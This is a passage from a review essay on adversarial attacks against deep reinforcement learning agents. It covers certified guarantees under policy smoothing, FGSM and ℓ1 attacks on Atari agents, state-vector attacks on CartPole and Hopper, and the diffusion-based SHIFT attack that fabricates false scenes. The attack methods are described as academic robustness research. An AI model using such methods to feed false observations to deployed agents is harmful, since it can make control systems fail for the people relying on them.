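The attacker may spend this budget on a few critical steps and may adapt to everything that has happened so far. If the agent reaches a given return with probability *p* under noise alone, it still does so under any such attack with probability at least

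$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\big).$$

Suppose a CartPole agent keeps the pole up for the full episode in 95% of noisy runs. The guarantee is 87% when *B* is half of σ, 74% when *B* equals σ, and 36% when *B* is twice σ.

The theorem assumes nothing about the network or the environment and also covers continuous actions. Its guarantee applies only to the agent that acts on noisy readings, so Kumar and colleagues also add noise during training. To certify an average return, they run 10,000 episodes, estimate how often the agent reaches each level of return, and apply the formula to those estimates. The resulting certificate holds with 95% confidence.

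Kumar and colleagues plotted results for a smoothed CartPole agent that reads the last five state vectors. Its guaranteed return under any attack was higher than an undefended agent's return under one actual attack. When they attacked the smoothed agent, it did much better than its guarantee, but they could not tell whether the guarantee was loose or the attack weak. Their proof that the guarantee's formula cannot be improved in general uses a one-step game in which a single threshold decides the outcome. A CartPole agent can correct a wrong push at the next step, which the formula does not account for.

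### Comparing certified budgets with attacks

An attack on every step quickly uses up a total budget, even one that looks large next to the budget for each step. In CartPole, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 allows an ℓ2 change of 0.1 at each step, which over 200 steps comes to 0.1 × √200 ≈ 1.41. An agent smoothed with noise of σ = 0.2 would have almost no guarantee against that attacker. A total budget of 0.2, for which the guarantee in the example is 74%, allows only four steps at full strength.

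However, successful attacks can be short. The learned adversary Franzmeyer and colleagues tested made the pole fall after about nine steps with an ℓ2 budget of 0.05 at each step, which gives a total ℓ2 norm of about 0.15 over the nine steps. If the agent in the example used the same input scale and σ = 0.2, it would keep the pole up in at least 81% of episodes against any attack of that total size.

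The gap between certified budgets and those of successful attacks is much wider for simulated robots. CARRL, SortRL and CROP's action certificates require discrete actions, so they do not apply to the usual Hopper agent, which lost most of its return at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.075. Policy smoothing does apply, but that budget allows a total ℓ2 change of about 7.9 over 1,000 steps. Certifying the agent against a change that large would require noise on each input several times the input's ordinary variation, which would leave the agent little information for keeping its balance.

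## Why have image-based agents been studied more?

Nie and colleagues report certification rates only for Atari games, continuing a preference that was even stronger in the first research on attacks.

### Four games and three training algorithms

Huang and colleagues attacked agents that play Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained the agents with DQN and with two algorithms that learn a probability for each action, TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) and A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic). Each agent's input was the usual four screens of 84 × 84 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. For each game and algorithm, the researchers trained five agents, kept up to three of the best, and averaged each result over ten episodes.

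In many cases, FGSM with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001 cut the score by half or more. That budget is about a quarter of the smallest step in an 8-bit image, so, as Huang and colleagues point out, the altered screen is indistinguishable from the original once both are converted to 8 bits. An attacker who could change only what the game displays could not carry out this attack, because the change would vanish when the computer stored the screen as an 8-bit image. The attacker has to alter the numbers just before they enter the network, and an attack on a state vector needs the same access.

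The ℓ1 version did the most harm for a given ε. With ε = 0.001, its total budget is about 28, enough to turn 28 of the 28,224 inputs from black to white. In one Pong example, the attack drew a false ball below the real one. Huang and colleagues recommend this version when the change does not have to be imperceptible.

DQN agents were more vulnerable than agents trained with the other two algorithms, although all three used the same network architecture. Perturbations computed on a substitute agent also lowered scores, but they were less effective than white-box attacks, and least effective when the substitute was trained with a different algorithm.

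Huang and colleagues describe their work as the first to show adversarial examples to an agent after training. They cite an earlier report by Behzadan and Munir, but describe it as a study of interference *during* training. In their 2024 survey, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, Schott, Delas and colleagues credit Behzadan and Munir with showing that DQN agents are vulnerable, and describe Huang and colleagues' result as later support. Like Huang and colleagues, Behzadan and Munir attacked agents that read images.

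### From game screens to control tasks

Pattanaik and colleagues summarise two more studies from 2017. Kos and Song attacked an A3C agent on Atari with a method similar to FGSM. They added noise only when the agent's value estimate exceeded a threshold, reasoning that interference matters most when the agent is likely to win. They also retrained the agent under attack, which made it more resilient. Lin and colleagues' "strategically timed" and "enchanting" attacks also worked from images, and the enchanting attack relied on a model that predicts future video frames.

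In December 2017, Pattanaik and colleagues pointed out that all these earlier attacks had used image inputs. They tested their own attacks on state vectors in CartPole, Mountain Car, Hopper and HalfCheetah. Mandlekar and colleagues were perturbing states at about the same time. Pattanaik and colleagues wrote that this other attack looked for false states that would minimize the agent's control signal, and objected that weak control signals are not necessarily the most harmful. They also complained that the results varied widely, and that Mandlekar and colleagues compared the best of several agents instead of the average.

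Attacks on control tasks therefore appeared in the same year as the first attacks on Atari agents.

### Counting studies by input

There seems to be no published count of studies by input type. Schott and colleagues' survey classifies attacks by what they change, their goal and how much access they need, but does not count the environments in which researchers tested them.

The tally below is small and rough. Its first row contains the attacks by Huang and colleagues and by Pattanaik and colleagues, plus the 2017 attacks that either group discusses. The second row contains nine later studies of false observations.

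| Period | Images only | State vectors only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Behzadan and Munir; Huang and colleagues; Kos and Song; Lin and colleagues | Pattanaik and colleagues; Mandlekar and colleagues | none |
| 2019–2022 | Inkawhich and colleagues | Russo and Proutiere; Weng and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues (2021); Franzmeyer and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues (2020); Sun and colleagues (PA-AD); Tekgul and Marchal; Pan and colleagues |

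The second row favours work on state vectors, so its proportions are a poor guide to the whole field. It does show that by 2020, researchers were testing the same attack or defence on both kinds of input. Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper covered Atari games and six tasks in MuJoCo, the physics simulator used for Hopper and Humanoid. The survey lists only two software libraries specific to robust reinforcement learning, and one of them, Robust RL Suite, consists of MuJoCo tasks.

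Some methods now work only on low-dimensional inputs. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) note that training against a learned adversary, as in ATLA, takes a lot of computation and does not scale to images, and that the same is true of two defences based on game theory. The claim that researchers neglect state vectors was largely true in 2017, but it is no longer true for simulated robots.

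### Reasons that researchers give

Researchers have most often cited the large number of inputs in an image. Pattanaik and colleagues repeat Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that images are easy to attack because they have so many pixels. The survey likewise attributes the vulnerability of neural networks to their "vast input dimensions", and Sun and colleagues call attacks a particular concern for agents with high-dimensional image inputs. There is only weak evidence that having few inputs protects an agent, but researchers could still have chosen images because they believed it. Huang and colleagues instead say they chose their four games for variety, since some include several enemies.

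Pattanaik and colleagues also observe that most attacks on agents resemble attacks on image classifiers. The survey's summary table supports this. Counting variants separately, it lists 37 attacks that alter observations to change the agent's immediate decision. According to the survey's descriptions, 31 of them come from supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples, and only six were new methods for reinforcement learning. The survey also describes five general software libraries, in addition to the two specialised ones. All five were designed mainly for supervised learning.

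Some researchers also worked in both fields. Huang's team included Ian Goodfellow, who introduced FGSM, and Nicolas Papernot, who led the work on CleverHans, one of the earliest attack libraries.

Atari agents suited these methods because they choose from a short list of actions, which can take the place of a classifier's labels. But CartPole agents also choose from a short list, and FGSM works on any network whose gradients the attacker can compute. Schott and colleagues note that altering an observation only means changing a vector, which is easy in any environment. Researchers began with images because of the tools they inherited, but they could have used the same tools to test state vectors.

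### Reasons inferred from the record

Atari's status as the standard benchmark is a plausible reason for using images, though none of these researchers say so. DQN had become known for its Atari scores, and a successful attack on a famous result attracts attention. But Huang and colleagues could easily have used other tasks. They ran their experiments in rllab, a software framework introduced in a paper on benchmarks for continuous control, and two members of the team, Yan Duan and Pieter Abbeel, had co-written that paper.

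Image-based agents took more training, so ease of training doesn't explain why they were studied more. Huang and colleagues trained each of their TRPO and A3C agents on images for 200 million steps, which took between one and a half and two days. Zhang and colleagues trained their ordinary Hopper agents, which take state vectors as input, for two million steps.

An invisible change also makes a striking demonstration. Huang and colleagues emphasise in their abstract that the perturbations do not interfere with human perception. Readers can check this by looking at two pictures, but they cannot make the same check with two lists of joint angles. This probably helped draw attention to image attacks. It cannot have been the only reason for the interest, because Huang and colleagues also tested the visible ℓ1 attack and found it the most damaging.

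Researchers have no agreed perturbation budget for state vectors with mixed units, which may have discouraged some from studying them. The survey recommends a single norm for pixels, but a separate budget for each feature when features have different scales. Its examples show that practice is unsettled. It cites three works on budgets for feature vectors, but in one, Lin and colleagues attacked agents that read images, and in another, Gleave and colleagues set no numerical budget for the victim's observations. The survey also cites work by Pattanaik and colleagues and a 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues under changes to the environment's dynamics, although both limited the size of false observations. These may be simple citation errors. In any case, mixed units did not stop research on simulated robots, because researchers normalised the inputs.

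The last possible reason is that an attacker can interfere with a camera from outside the computer. Tekgul and Marchal note that an attacker who can rewrite the agent's memory does not need small perturbations. Huang and colleagues suggest that paint on a road might confuse a lane-following car, but they did not test this, and their own attack needed access to the numbers inside the computer. Some state vectors can also be altered from outside. The survey gives the example of false sensor readings that destabilise the frequency of a power grid. Tekgul and Marchal's objection therefore applies to many laboratory attacks on images, but not to every attack on a state vector.

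### False scenes instead of small errors

Researchers working on images have recently begun to abandon perturbation limits such as ℓ∞. Sun and colleagues argue that perturbations within these limits don't change the meaning of a scene. In their driving example, PGD with a budget of 15/255 adds visible noise but leaves every pedestrian in the same place, so a defence that removes the noise can recover the true scene.

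SHIFT, an attack by Sun and colleagues, replaces the whole image with a realistic false one. It uses a diffusion model, a network that generates an image by removing noise in many small steps. They train the model to generate the next image from the previous four images and actions, using recordings of the environment without an attack.

While generating the false image, the attack also adjusts it in two ways. The first uses the victim's critic to lower *Q(s, π(ŝ))*, the estimated value, in the true state *s*, of the action the victim would take in response to the false image *ŝ*. The second makes the image more realistic using an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce ordinary images. The autoencoder reproduces unusual images poorly, so the attack changes the image to reduce the reproduction error.

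SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O bases each false image on the true history, and can remove a pedestrian from a crossing while leaving the rest of the street unchanged. SHIFT-I bases each image on the images the victim has already seen, so it can build a consistent false journey. For example, the car might appear to have passed the crossing when it is still approaching.

Sun and colleagues tested the attacks on agents that read images from four Atari games, Doom and a driving simulator. The table shows average scores in the Atari game Freeway against DP-DQN, a defence that uses its own diffusion model to reconstruct the true screen. An ordinary DQN agent scores 34.1 without an attack.

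| Attack | Average score |
|---|---|
| PGD, budget 15/255 | 29.0 |
| PA-AD, budget 15/255 | 29.0 |
| Rotating the image by 1° | 27.2 |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 |

Sun and colleagues say that SHIFT breaks all known defences and lowers rewards by more than 50% in various environments, but some of the losses they report are smaller. In Freeway, DP-DQN under SHIFT-O scored only 36% below the ordinary agent without an attack. In Doom, when SHIFT-O attacked a quarter of the steps, four of the five defended agents scored less than 20% below the ordinary agent's 75.4.

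The attacker also has to know the victim's policy and defences, see the true state in real time, and train a separate diffusion model for each environment. The false images may look more natural than noisy ones, but they are no easier to get to the agent.

Franzmeyer and colleagues had a similar idea earlier, for state vectors. Sun and colleagues compare SHIFT-I to this earlier method, called the illusory attack, which they say does not scale to images. In CartPole, the attacker only had to simulate a second pole and report its four numbers. Generating a consistent street scene takes a much larger model.

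### Robots seen through a camera

Studies of robot control do not always use state vectors. The benchmark *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, June 2026) tests agents on 20 simulated control tasks. Ten come from MetaWorld, a set of robot-arm tasks, and ten from the DeepMind Control Suite, which includes walking and balancing. Both collections can supply positions and speeds directly, but every agent in the benchmark reads images, and the attacks alter only those images.

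The four agents belong to the Dreamer family. Each compresses its images into an internal state, learns to predict how that state will change, and trains its policy on imagined sequences. Zhang, Tan and colleagues call this internal simulator a world model. They chose images because they are interested in robots that must act on camera input in settings such as factories.

The attacks used FGSM and PGD under an ℓ∞ limit, with five objectives. Two targeted the policy, by changing its action distribution or its randomness. The other three lowered the estimated value, shifted the internal state, or disrupted the agent's predictions of that state, and they could do as much harm as attacks on the policy. Early or frequent perturbations were especially harmful. Filtering the images helped little when the attacker took the filter into account.

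ARB4WM would therefore count as robotics research if papers were sorted by task, and as image research if they were sorted by input. Its emphasis on attacks through a world model is new, but it uses the same kind of inputs and ℓ∞ limit as Huang and colleagues did in 2017.

### Vectors from real systems

The neglect is clearer for state vectors that mix measurements, categories and flags. Hopper's inputs all describe one simulated body, whereas an agent that defends a computer network might read traffic volumes, port numbers and on/off alarms. The survey lists network security, energy management and industrial control among the applications that need robust agents, but it treats "feature vectors" as a single class.

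Schott and colleagues also state that changes to feature vectors have a stronger effect than changes to pixels, because each feature carries more meaning, but they cite no measurement for this. Their claim suggests the opposite of the older belief that images are easier to attack. Neither view is based on an experiment that varies only the type of input.

A few studies test vectors from such applications, including Liu's on medical questionnaires and the one on voltage control, but neither offers a general way to define a small change.

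Sun and colleagues' definition of a realistic image might help with state vectors. They call a state valid if some policy could reach it from the usual starting states, and realistic if it lies within a fixed ℓ2 distance of a valid state. Checking validity doesn't require a common unit, and it would rule out a contact flag of 0.05 or a cosine and sine that match no angle. But the ℓ2 distance still combines quantities measured in different units.
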